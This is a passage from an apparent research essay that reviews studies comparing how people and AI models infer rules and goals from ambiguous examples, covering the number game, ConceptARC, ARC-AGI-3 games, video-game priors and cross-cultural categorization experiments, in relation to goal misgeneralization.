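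Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that people move flexibly between rules and similarity, while o1-mini relies more on mathematical rules. They base this partly on the prior weight on rules that best fitted each set of answers, which was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini. The o1-mini estimate is weak evidence, because it comes from a version of the fitted model that matched o1-mini's answers poorly, and because accepting only the number shown barely counts as following a mathematical rule. Their better evidence comes from pairs of examples. Given 10 and 3, people became gradually less willing to accept numbers further away, while o1-mini showed no such gradient.

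The conclusion also rests on one model. When Bazigaran and Sohn tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B, the answers were less systematic. DeepSeek-V3 mostly failed to go beyond the examples, and Llama-3-8B sometimes accepted nearly every number.

### 15, 39, 35

*CogGym* later tested newer models on number game sets from the same human dataset, as part of a much larger comparison. In one case, people saw 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether the program was likely to produce 41 next. Two of the 11 participants (18%) thought so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 were each asked ten times and answered yes every time, on the grounds that all the numbers are odd.

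The researchers explain this as people hedging between "odd numbers" and "numbers in the teens and thirties". The size principle gives some support for hedging. The range from 15 to 39 contains 25 numbers, half as many as there are odd numbers up to 100, so three examples favour it by 2³, or 8 to 1, before priors. The examples also fit a narrower mathematical rule than "odd", because all three are one less than a multiple of four. Participants may not have noticed this rule, which fits 25 numbers up to 100 but excludes 41. To be sure that 41 belongs to the set, a player needs a prior that strongly favours short, familiar rules.

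The researchers searched for items where the strongest models disagreed with a clear human consensus, so this case doesn't show how often people and models differ so sharply. They call the examples "illustrative rather than representative". With only 11 participants, the true share of people who would accept 41 could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 50%.

The overall results of *CogGym* are a better guide. The paper covers 258 experiments from 100 papers, mostly about everyday reasoning, and tests 50 models. Its main measure is R², the square of the correlation between people's average answers and a model's. A value of 1 would mean the model's averages rise and fall exactly in line with people's.

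| Material | Best model | One half of the participants against the other, adjusted for sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best on all three. The last column is a demanding target because both halves took part in the same study. When the researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with new participants, the new averages matched the old ones with an R² of 0.84. This is an easier target, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was still well short of it, scoring 0.62 on the same experiments.

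The gap doesn't seem to come from models being too clever to answer as people do. In the 11 experiments with published accuracy scores, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, and Gemini matched people best in the experiments where its accuracy was highest relative to theirs. Agreement with people has risen more slowly than scores on mathematics and coding tests. Among models with public weights, larger ones agreed with people more, but newer ones did no better on text or images after the researchers controlled for size. The newest models in the comparison date from April 2026, so current ones may score higher.

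Across the text and image experiments, repeated runs of one model varied less than human participants did, so ten runs aren't equivalent to ten people. Claude Opus showed about 10% of the human variability and GPT-5.2 about 72%. If a model answers yes to 41 in all ten runs, that shows only that yes is its preferred answer, not that it is certain about 41.

The researchers also asked models to estimate how a group of people would answer, which bears more directly on the human standard. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on text, this reduced the typical distance from the actual distribution of human answers from 0.29 to 0.11. Random halves of the participants differ by about 0.05. A model can evidently predict fairly well what people would infer without making the same inference itself. A designer who wants a system to meet the human standard might therefore do better to have it predict people's conclusions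 than to rely on it sharing their inductive bias.

Training a model on human answers did not bring its answers closer to people's in this comparison. Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, scored 0.42 on text. The ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size and generation scored 0.48, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Rules in people's own words

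In the number game, researchers must infer a person's rule from a pattern of answers, but Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) had the rules in writing in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles like Chollet's but easier for people. Each puzzle illustrates one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", and the set has 480 test grids.

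The human answers came from an earlier study, in which online volunteers saw the puzzles as pictures, drew their answers and described the rule they had used. Beger and colleagues asked three models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to produce a grid and state a rule. In the main comparison, the models received each grid as rows of digits, in which each digit stood for a colour, and could run Python code.

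Team members then sorted the rules into three categories. A rule was "correct-intended" if it fitted the examples and used the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit them. One person classified each rule and a second reviewed the classification. When four raters independently sorted 192 of the rules, they agreed 85% of the time on average.

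In one puzzle, the examples remove the top and bottom objects from a stack. A volunteer wrote almost exactly that. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. The raters called this rule unintended, although it also fitted every example. In another puzzle, the answer is the middle colour in a row. Claude's rule, which gave the right answer, was to find the colours that appeared least often, put their numbers in order and choose the second smallest.

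The table shows how the raters classified the rules that came with correct grids.

| | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

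The model o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but the raters found an unintended rule behind about one in five of its correct grids, compared with one in thirty for people. Of the people's rules that could be classified, 91% were intended.

That last figure assumes that the unclassified rules were like the rest. If none of them had been intended, people's share of intended rules would be 74%, about the same as o3's. Many of the unclassified rules were probably careless, since volunteers sometimes wrote nothing useful, but the gap between people and models, 91% against 73%, is less certain than it looks. The earlier study also collected no rules from people whose grids were wrong, and unintended rules would be more common among them if people resemble the models.

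People's unintended rules also seem to differ in kind from the models'. Beger and colleagues counted the words in the rules and found that people usually mentioned objects and shapes, while the models more often mentioned cells, rows and numbers. The models used object words even less in their unintended rules, but people's use of them didn't drop.

A model's stated rule might not be the one it used to produce its grid. The rule described the grid in over 90% of cases, which is some evidence that the model used it but not proof, because several rules can produce the same grid. When the team ran a sample of 48 test grids three times, each model's rule stayed in the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. Some of that variation may come from the raters, but the models did not have one settled reading of every puzzle.

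### Pictures for people, digits for models

People looked at coloured shapes, while the models read digits. Digits have an order and colours don't, so a rule about the "second smallest" colour is natural for a solver that sees only numbers. This raises the earlier problem of whether a person and a program can have the same data. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given rows of digits would take the same shortcuts. They object to researchers who treat high scores on the digit version as evidence of humanlike abstraction.

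The models also received the grids as pictures, which should make the comparison fairer. Accuracy fell steeply, to 29% for o3 and below 7% for the other two, largely because the models misread the grids. Yet among the rules that fitted the examples, on average 30% were unintended with digits and 27% with pictures, so the digits can't fully explain the unintended rules. However, the models could use Python to turn an image back into numbers, so using pictures may not have removed the digits completely.

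In a further test, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit in two sets of Chollet's puzzles with a symbol such as "&" or "%" and gave both versions to GPT-5.2. On the older and easier set, accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. They suspect that the model had become too used to the digits in training, although strings of symbols may be harder for it to read. The symbols stood for the same colours, so a person looking at the coloured grids would not have been affected.

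### Who decided what was intended?

The raters compared each rule with one supplied by ConceptARC's designers, two of whom were also on Beger's team. "Intended" here means what the designers had in mind. Beger and colleagues add that an unintended rule differs from the rule based on humanlike abstraction but is not wrong.

For 476 of the 480 test grids, at least one volunteer gave the rule the designers intended, but the human standard depends on what people generally infer, not on whether one person finds the rule. Across all human attempts, 73% produced a correct grid and 74% of those came with an intended rule, so 54% of attempts had both. Only about 5% of attempts came with a rule that the raters could identify as unintended or incorrect. The remaining 41% had a wrong grid or no usable rule, so the true share of people who saw the intended rule could be anywhere from 54% to 95%. Many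 of these puzzles are probably clear enough to pass a 90% agreement threshold, but the data can't confirm it.

Two programmers' attempts to extend Chollet's puzzles show how people can read the same examples differently. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a puzzle whose examples are all 3 × 3 grids with one grey cell in each row. The grey cell's position determines the row's new colour. Two programs generate further examples using different rules, both of which fit the originals. ARC-GEN keeps the grids at 3 × 3, while the earlier RE-ARC produces wider grids, divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to the region that contains the odd-coloured cell.

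The researchers chose ARC-GEN as their main source because a solver would have little reason to infer the wider rule. Much like the human standard, this reason depends on what a reasonable solver would conclude, but the researchers judged that themselves. When they asked recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write programs for the rules and tested those programs on RE-ARC's examples, only about 3% passed. Under ARC-GEN's reading of the rules, most of those failures don't count against the models. Differences between the two generators aren't a clean measure of human disagreement, though, because ARC-GEN's author aimed to stay close to the original examples.

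*PotARCin* also includes 50 new puzzles, each with some wrong answers made by people. A few were real mistakes by members of the team, and the puzzles' creators invented others. The five models wrongly accepted between 47% and 71% of these answers as following the rule, far more than for most kinds of computer-made error. The researchers suggest that human mistakes often come from a related but incorrect reading of the rule. If enough people shared such a reading, it would be the intended one by the human standard, and the answer key would be wrong. The team's check can't rule this out, because a puzzle passed if at least one of two or three colleagues solved it.

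### Right answers from unintended rules

When Claude used an unintended rule to pick the middle colour, its answer was the same one the intended rule would have given, so it would be odd to call the result goal misgeneralization. Like the CoinRun agent before anyone moved the coin, Claude had the wrong rule by the human standard but had not yet been given a case where the two rules lead to different answers.

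Gemini's answer to the stack puzzle is a better candidate. Its rule also fitted the examples, but on the test grid it gave a different answer from the designers' rule, "remove the top and bottom objects". If people would infer the designers' rule from those examples, Gemini generalized competently to the wrong rule. An answer based on a rule that didn't fit the examples would be an ordinary mistake.

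Based on the published figures, the test grids failed to expose an estimated half of o3's unintended rules on the digit version. Its grid was correct about 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule, and still correct about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. Sometimes no available test would have exposed the unintended rule. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, for example, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, a rule that would have worked on all the puzzle's test grids.

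More test grids should expose more unintended rules. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids. They tested recent models with public weights. The most accurate, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Mistakes in applying the right rule must account for some of the difference, since a solver that used the right rule and solved each grid 90% of the time would complete all ten only 35% of the time. The study didn't classify the models' rules, so it can't separate these mistakes from unintended rules.

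Results from a smaller model trained from scratch on the puzzles are clearer evidence that too few examples were part of the problem. With three examples per puzzle, the model solved all ten test grids in 2% of puzzles. With 24, it did so in 58%, a higher share than any larger model reached with three. The extra examples gave it more practice, but also eliminated many rules that three examples had left possible.

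Mondorf and colleagues checked each puzzle by hand and corrected the 6% that were ambiguous or inconsistent. They also asked an independent annotator which of the 16 concepts each puzzle illustrated, and the annotator chose the intended one 97% of the time. But choosing a concept from a list is much easier than finding the rule, and one annotator can't show how much people agree. Nobody has reported giving the new puzzles to a group of people, so there is no human score to compare with the 23%.

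## Experiments on people who must work out a game's goal unaided

Someone who starts an unfamiliar video game without instructions has to work out what counts as winning, whereas people who solve number and grid puzzles already know what kind of answer to give. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built such a game for *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) and altered its graphics to find out what knowledge players relied on.

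### A key, a door and no instructions

The game has platforms joined by ladders, along with spikes, a pink monster, a key and a door. The player earns a reward only by picking up the key and then reaching the door, which ends the game. Touching the monster, jumping on the spikes or falling below the lowest platform resets the game. The researchers recruited 120 people online for each version and asked them to finish as quickly as possible with the arrow keys, but told them nothing about the goal. The versions below had the same layout, reward and shortest route.

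| What players saw | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
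| No object cues at all | About 20 minutes | About 40 |

How long players took is only a rough guide to how well they guessed the goal, because a player who knows the goal may still not see where to stand or climb. The order in which players reached things is better evidence. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door when the game had its original pictures, but only 42 of 120 players did when plain blocks replaced them.

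Until a player wins, the game gives almost no evidence about its goal, so players rely on their prior beliefs to decide where to go first. Those who headed for the key did so because they already knew what keys and doors are for and how game designers use them, not because they had generalized from rewards. Much of what people seem to infer from the data in such a game is therefore knowledge they had before playing.

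Some of that knowledge is more general. Plain blocks have no meaning, but they stand out from the background, and people seem to treat anything that stands out as worth visiting. Hiding the blocks among decoys raised the average time from 4.3 to 7.7 minutes. Dubey and colleagues note that infants have a basic notion of objects at two months but can't recognize individual objects quickly and accurately until about 18 to 24 months. They suggest that the earlier a prior develops, the more it matters in these games. If so, the human standard is more reliable when a goal depends on what counts as an object than when it depends on what a key means, because more people will share the first kind of knowledge.

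In the version with misleading pictures, the monster looked like a coin, the spikes looked like ice cream, and the key and door looked dangerous. Players' knowledge misled them, and they took longer than players who saw plain blocks. Most people shown only the opening screen would presumably say that the goal was to collect the coins and ice cream, so that would be the intended goal by the human standard. Players must have given up this idea after dying a few times from touching the ice cream. A defender of the standard can reply that the deaths are data too, but then the intended goal changes during play even though the game stays the same.

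In the version with no object cues, many people quit before finishing, and the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep others playing. If the 20-minute average covers only people who finished, it understates the difficulty.

### The same changes for a program

The new pictures might simply have made the game harder to see. To check this, Dubey and colleagues tested the effect of similar picture changes on a reinforcement learning agent with a curiosity bonus, an extra incentive to explore. The full game was too hard for the agent, so they used a smaller one in which a robot has to reach a princess. With the original pictures, 40 people finished this game in just under a minute, using about 3,000 inputs. Another 40 people played it with uninformative pictures and needed two minutes and 6,500 inputs. The agent needed about 4 million inputs for each version.

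Removing the meanings, the distinct objects or the cues about where to walk and climb made no significant difference to the agent. It slowed down only when things of the same kind no longer looked alike, which nearly doubled the number of steps it took. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image and so tends to treat similar-looking things alike. The agent therefore had its own prior, from its architecture. Each average covers five successful runs, so the results leave out any failures.

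The experiment is close to a test of redrawing the coin in CoinRun as a purple square. Changing the game's pictures changed what people did but hardly affected the agent. However, the experiment measured how quickly people and the agent found a goal that the game enforced. Nobody moved the princess afterwards to find out whether they had learned to reach her or just to reach that spot.

### The princess and the hidden rewards

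In another game from the same paper, people's priors led them away from reward. The screen shows a robot and a princess, and some of the empty space contains hidden rewards. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random, also run 30 times, earned almost four times as much because it stumbled on the hidden rewards.

If the intended goal is the reward as written, players should have searched the empty space first, and the random agent came closer to doing what was wanted. The players got it right, and the agent was lucky, if the intended goal is the one people saw. Dubey and colleagues call the players' result suboptimal, so they are judging by the written reward. They use the game to warn that strong priors can restrict exploration. The choice of goal also depends on what players thought they had to do. If they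 were told to finish as quickly as possible, as in the main experiment, they followed that instruction.

The game is a weaker counterexample to the human standard than it first appears, because these players had seen only the screen, whereas a reinforcement learner's training data include every reward it has received. Someone who read a log of a thousand random runs and saw points awarded repeatedly in the same empty places would probably stop believing that only the princess mattered. The game is better evidence against the shortcut of showing people the learner's surroundings without its record of rewards.

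Even with the log, people might disagree. Some would conclude that the designer wanted the robot to search for hidden points. Others might suspect a bug, because a designer who cared about those places would probably have marked them, and would have had little reason to draw a princess.

### Sorting pieces into buckets

Pictures matter less in the Game of Hidden Rules. The player moves coloured shapes from a board into buckets at its four corners. A hidden rule, which the player must discover, determines which moves are allowed, and a piece goes back to its place if the move breaks the rule. In *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules*, Pulick, Menkov and colleagues (2023) varied this rule.

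| Where a piece must go | Difficulty for the algorithms |
|---|---|
| The bucket nearest to its quarter of the board | Easiest |
| Bottom left, then top right, and so on in turn | Second |
| Top left, then each next bucket clockwise | Third |
| A particular bucket for each of the four shapes | Hardest |

A random move has a one-in-four chance of being right under any of these rules. About 25 people played under each rule, and Pulick and colleagues judged that a player understood it once they made ten correct moves in a row. Ten random moves would all be correct with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. The researchers also ran two reinforcement learning algorithms 50 times on each rule, without any earlier training, and counted their mistakes.

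For both algorithms, the rules' difficulty followed the order in the table, and every pair of rules differed significantly. People found the rules about equally hard. The only significant difference among the six pairs was that the alternating rule was harder than the nearest-bucket rule. Pulick and colleagues suggest that people did similarly well on different rules because all of them are close to patterns people already expect, such as moving clockwise.

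The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. Groups of 25 people are too small to reveal moderate differences, and the algorithms' order partly reflects how the researchers described the board to them. In that description, a star in one square was unrelated to a star in the next, which made rules about shape especially hard to learn.

Loosening the rules made them all easier for the algorithms, as one would expect when there are more ways to play without mistakes. Surprisingly, people found the looser versions of the alternating and clockwise rules harder, even though they were far more likely to make ten correct moves in a row by luck. In one looser version of the clockwise rule, every second piece can go in any bucket, so the chance of such a run is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

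The researchers' explanation is that people work partly by elimination, and looser rules give them fewer rejected moves to learn from. An accepted move fits many possible rules, so the feedback is less specific. Accepted moves can also hide what a player has inferred. Someone who always goes clockwise will never make a mistake under the looser clockwise rule, and neither will someone who knows that every second move is free. The algorithms don't have to work out which of these is the real rule, because either way of playing earns full marks.

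How easily a learner picks up a rule is a clue to its inductive bias, so these results suggest that people and simple reinforcement learners would often resolve ambiguous feedback differently. The results are much weaker evidence about language models, which start with a great deal of human knowledge.

### Games without keys or doors

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents 135 games without instructions, designed to avoid drawing on the cultural knowledge that helped Dubey's players. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and can use a few keys and sometimes click on a cell. The opening message says only that the goal is to win. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the controls, and a level ends when the player meets its hidden win condition.

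The designers ban letters, numbers, recognizable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". They allow objects, simple geometry, basic physics such as gravity, and things that act with a purpose, in keeping with Chollet's view of which priors a fair test can rely on. In the earlier experiment's terms, the games keep objects but remove their meanings.

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. It paid them between $115 and $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They had one attempt at each game, with a limit of 30 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. When a game didn't meet this standard, the developers studied replays to see where players got stuck, then revised the game or dropped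 it.

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two people have solved each game, not that most people can. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 complete wins in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players who tried r11l completed it, but only two of 14 completed bp35.

Two in ten is a lenient threshold, far below the 90% agreement that a defender of the human standard might require before saying that a game has an intended goal. If each person had only a 20% chance of completing a game, at least two of ten would complete it about 62% of the time.

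People can fail to finish a game and still understand its goal. In bp35, at least ten of the 14 players cleared six or more of the nine levels, which they could hardly have done without some idea of the goal. In ka59, three of ten players never cleared the first level, and the replays alone don't show whether they misunderstood the goal or just the controls.

### Thinking aloud

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked people to think aloud while they played the public games. They analysed 144 completed games from 64 people, using a language model to match speech and actions to each game's rules. They checked 100 of the model's judgements about when a player had recognized a rule, and 97 were correct.

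Players seldom guessed a rule in advance. In 1,425 cases, the researchers could date both when a player recognized a rule and when the player first triggered it. Recognition came first in only 57 of these, or 4%. In one, a player decided that a green endpoint was the goal and headed for it. The designers had ruled out using green to mean "go", but the endpoint's position at the end of a path was probably enough of a hint. In Dubey's original game, nearly everyone acted as if they knew about the key from the start. These are different measures, but the contrast suggests that much of people's success at guessing goals depends on familiar pictures.

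People still drew on games they knew. In 37 of the 144 playthroughs, players compared the game with something outside it. One player took an object for a teleport pipe like those in Mario, then dropped the idea when it didn't work. On 57 occasions, players hadn't worked out the level's goal, and on 21 of those they had no candidate in mind. The sample includes only people who eventually won, so it leaves out those who held on to a wrong goal until they gave up.

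Half of the playthroughs also contain what Liu and colleagues call qualitative descriptions, such as that an enemy follows the player's path, without specifying how far behind it stays. Only 14% of successful runs by language models contained such descriptions. This is a practical problem for the human standard, because if two candidate goals differ only in a detail that people never considered, asking them what they inferred won't settle which was intended.

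### From under 1% to 79%

The benchmark scores each level as (h/a)², where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the median number among people who completed the level. A model that took 100 actions where people take 10 would score 1%, but testing stops once a model has used five times the median, so any level it completes is worth at least 4%. Later levels count for more, and beating the median earns a small bonus. The best model at launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% overall, so it can't have completed more than about an eighth of the levels by weight.

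| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | Not reported |

The July score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports the 100% figure in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the two standard scores for November in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026).

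In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra could carry only its written notes from one move to the next, while the adapted setup also preserved its hidden reasoning. People remember their earlier thinking as they play, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with them. In that setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

Early models failed partly because they misread the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and found that the two models repeatedly mistook new games for Tetris, Breakout, Sokoban and CoinRun, then wasted moves on the wrong theory. People also compared new games with old ones in 26% of the playthroughs that Liu and colleagues analysed, and successful models did so in 22%, so the comparison can't be a mistake in itself. The early models went wrong by continuing to act on the comparison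 when it didn't fit.

The games' visual format may also have favored people. *DiG-bench* (2026) turned five of the public games into short strings of text, keeping the logic as close to the original as possible, and did not find the usual human advantage in number of steps. However, *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception was not what held models back, because special support software raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. The same software left it at 0% on another.

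### Whose goal a win confirms

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 wrote the win conditions themselves and used human players as a check. When too few people completed a game, the designers treated this as a fault in the game. This is close to the human standard because it uses people's inferences to judge whether a game conveys its goal. But the designers still defined the goal by what they had in mind, rather than by asking players what they thought it was and adopting the most common answer.

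The foundation rejected or revised the games in which people did worst, so people's success on the remaining games doesn't measure how often people infer a designer's goal in general. It does show that designers can convey goals to some strangers without words, using little more than objects, movement and a signal that a level is over.

That signal is the main difference between these games and the situations where the human standard matters. A player with the wrong goal usually stays stuck on the level until they think of a better one. The CoinRun agent had no such correction in training, because running to the right also got it the coin. Winning a game therefore shows that a player can find the designers' goal with the help of feedback, but not that the player would have chosen that goal when the evidence fitted another equally well.

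Occasionally the feedback is ambiguous too. In ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character, because the level fitted both that rule and the true one. The second level distinguished the two rules by requiring the player to match shapes and push them, but the model kept clicking targets to fill them and never recovered. The first level left the same kind of ambiguity as in goal misgeneralization, but this wasn't a case of it because the model was no longer playing competently.

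Models that now match or beat people's scores are very good at finding the designers' goals. Their first guesses may still differ from people's, and the score wouldn't show this because it counts actions, not what a player was trying to do. A small change to Dubey's plain-block game would test for a difference more directly. After people and a model had each won, the researchers could swap the colours of the key and the door, make both blocks harmless and give no reward for either. A player who then went first to the key's old colour would have learned something different from one who went first to its old place.

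## Studies of how far people generalize alike

The human standard yields an answer only if people who see the same examples mostly draw the same conclusion. The threshold suggested earlier would require 90% of people to make the same choice in a new case. Psychologists have compared how people of different cultures and ages make such choices, and have measured how much adults in a single country share even ordinary concepts.

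### Short stems or a general likeness

In *Cultural Preferences for Formal versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Norenzayan, Nisbett and colleagues tested 157 undergraduates at the University of Michigan: 52 European Americans, 52 Asian Americans, and 53 Chinese or Korean students who had lived in the United States for less than four years.

Each student placed 20 new drawings, one at a time, in one of two groups of four. In one set, all the flowers in one group had short stems and all those in the other had long stems. The flowers in each group also tended to share three other features, but none of these appeared on all four flowers. The new flower had the stem length of one group but otherwise looked more like the other. A student could therefore sort by a rule about a single feature or by overall resemblance.

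About two-thirds of the students had to say which group the drawing "belongs to", and the rest which group it was "most similar to". The table shows how often people followed the single feature. The last row comes from a much larger international rerun of the task.

| Who answered | "Belongs to" | "Most similar to" |
|---|---|---|
| European American students | 69% | 69% |
| Chinese and Korean students | 70% | 41% |
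| 7,396 people in many countries | 64% | 44% |

Norenzayan and colleagues conclude that European Americans are more willing to set intuition aside and follow a formal rule. But in this experiment, the difference appeared only when the researchers asked about similarity, and only 18 students from each background answered that question. The "belongs to" question is closer to what the human standard requires, because answering it means extending a category to a new case. The researchers predicted a cultural difference on this question too, but didn't find one.

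The American preference for rules has not replicated well. In five later experiments, American undergraduates and online workers mostly went by resemblance, whether the question used "belongs to" or "most similar to". Korean undergraduates in a sixth experiment mostly followed the rule for "belongs to" and resemblance for "most similar to". In the international rerun, the wording affected answers more in the more Western and wealthy countries than in the others. In the original study, however, it had made no difference to European Americans.

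The results depend on the method as well as the wording. People who sort unfamiliar objects into groups usually rely on one feature, but they tend to prefer overall resemblance when they choose between two ready-made groupings. Culture may have some influence, but changing the task affects the results more reliably than changing the country.

Many people in the international rerun must have switched between following a rule and going by resemblance from one drawing to the next. If each person had used one method throughout, individual scores on the "belongs to" question would have had a standard deviation of 48 percentage points, but it was 25.

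Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good*, gave a similar task to 411 people in the United States and Canada and 697 in mainland China. They first explained both methods, then asked how "a rational person" and "a reasonable person" would place each object. In both samples, people expected the reasonable person to go by resemblance more often than the rational person would. The effect was small, at 0.12 standard deviations in North America and 0.27 in China.

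This matters to anyone who wants to replace ordinary people's answers with those of an idealized judge, because even the choice between calling the judge "reasonable" and "rational" can affect what people think the judge would conclude. The Chinese participants also imagined dividing 100 units of money with another person. They would have given away 35 on average, but expected a reasonable person to give 46 and a rational person 29. The same people may therefore answer "What would you conclude?" and "What would a sensible person conclude?" differently.

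### Two blue squares

Some of the clearest cases of people inferring different rules from the same ambiguous evidence come from children. In *Relational Reasoning Across Cultures*, Carstensen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 55 three-year-olds and 60 adults in South Korea a toy that played music when an experimenter placed certain pairs of blocks on it. Two pairs of mismatched blocks started the music, and two pairs of identical blocks did not. One block, such as a blue square, was in both musical pairs.

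The music could therefore depend on the blue square or on the blocks being different from each other. In the test, people chose between a pair of blue squares and a yellow circle with a red triangle. In an earlier study with the same task, three-year-olds in the United States tended to choose the blue squares, while those in China tended to choose the mismatched pair. The 55 Korean children split almost evenly, with 29 choosing the mismatched pair.

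Korean adults were evenly divided too, at 52% for the mismatched pair, and adults in the United States and China had shown no clear preference either. This similarity across countries doesn't help the human standard, because adults within each country don't agree on an answer. With a 90% threshold, the toy has no intended rule in any of the three countries.

An even split can also come from guessing. Carstensen and colleagues think this is unlikely for the Korean children, partly because children of the same age elsewhere gave interpretable answers. They could have learned more by asking each child to choose several times, since a child who guesses will be less consistent than one who has settled on a rule.

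The researchers attribute the differences between children to priors. They propose that toddlers begin with little preference between rules about objects and rules about relations, and that experience then pushes them toward one or the other. Some of the evidence comes from an easier version of the task, which uses new blocks for every pair so that only a rule about whether the blocks are the same or different fits.

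| Korean children | Correct when the rule was "the same" | Correct when the rule was "different" |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 30 months | 68% | 50% |
| 3 years | 58% | 60% |
| 4 years | 79% | 85% |

In the United States, toddlers do well on this version, three-year-olds do badly, and four-year-olds do well again. A preference for objects would explain the dip, because it would lead three-year-olds to overlook a relation they could have noticed a year earlier. The Korean results follow a roughly similar pattern, but the three-year-olds' scores there are too close to 50% to show either success or failure.

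Language may be one source of the preference. Children learning English acquire nouns quickly, which may draw their attention to objects, while children learning Mandarin learn relatively more verbs. Korean parents use many verbs when talking to young children, but the children's own vocabularies lean towards nouns by about 30 months. Korean three-year-olds did not do as well as Chinese ones, which suggests that hearing verbs is not enough to keep children attentive to relations. The result fits better with the idea that learning nouns causes the dip.

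Carstensen and colleagues also cite a study in which Korean three-year-olds with larger vocabularies made fewer relational choices, while those with better grammar made more. None of this evidence can isolate the effect of language, since the countries also differ in schooling, parenting and much else.

The results from three-year-olds count against the idea that people share one natural prior, even though few defenders of the human standard would ask children that young to set it. Experience seems to change which rule a person finds obvious, so people who grow up using AI systems might find different rules obvious than their parents do.

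### Is a finch more like a whale or a penguin?

Adults who use the same word can differ in what they associate with it. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people in the United States. Half were given a target animal, such as a finch, and the other half a target politician, such as Abraham Lincoln. Each person saw 36 pairs of other animals or politicians and judged which of the two was more similar to the target. Every pair appeared twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't choosing at random.

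Marti and colleagues report that two people picked at random were as likely to disagree as to agree, with an average agreement of 50% and a range from 33% to 62%. These figures are hard to interpret. If a fraction p of people choose one of two answers, the probability that two of them agree is

p² + (1 − p)²,

which is never less than one half. In a large group, 33% can't be the simple chance that two people give the same answer, so the paper must be measuring agreement in some other way.

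Their main analysis, which is more informative, uses a statistical model that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. The model adds a group only if it improves the fit to the answers enough to justify the extra complexity. The analysis found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The chance that two people held the same version was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

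A second experiment used a different method and found similar numbers. A thousand people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Two people can therefore have different concepts of a seal and still agree about nearly every practical question. Under the human standard, their difference matters only if it changes their choice in a disambiguating test. A disagreement about gracefulness would rarely do that if the test were about a robot keeping seals off a beach.

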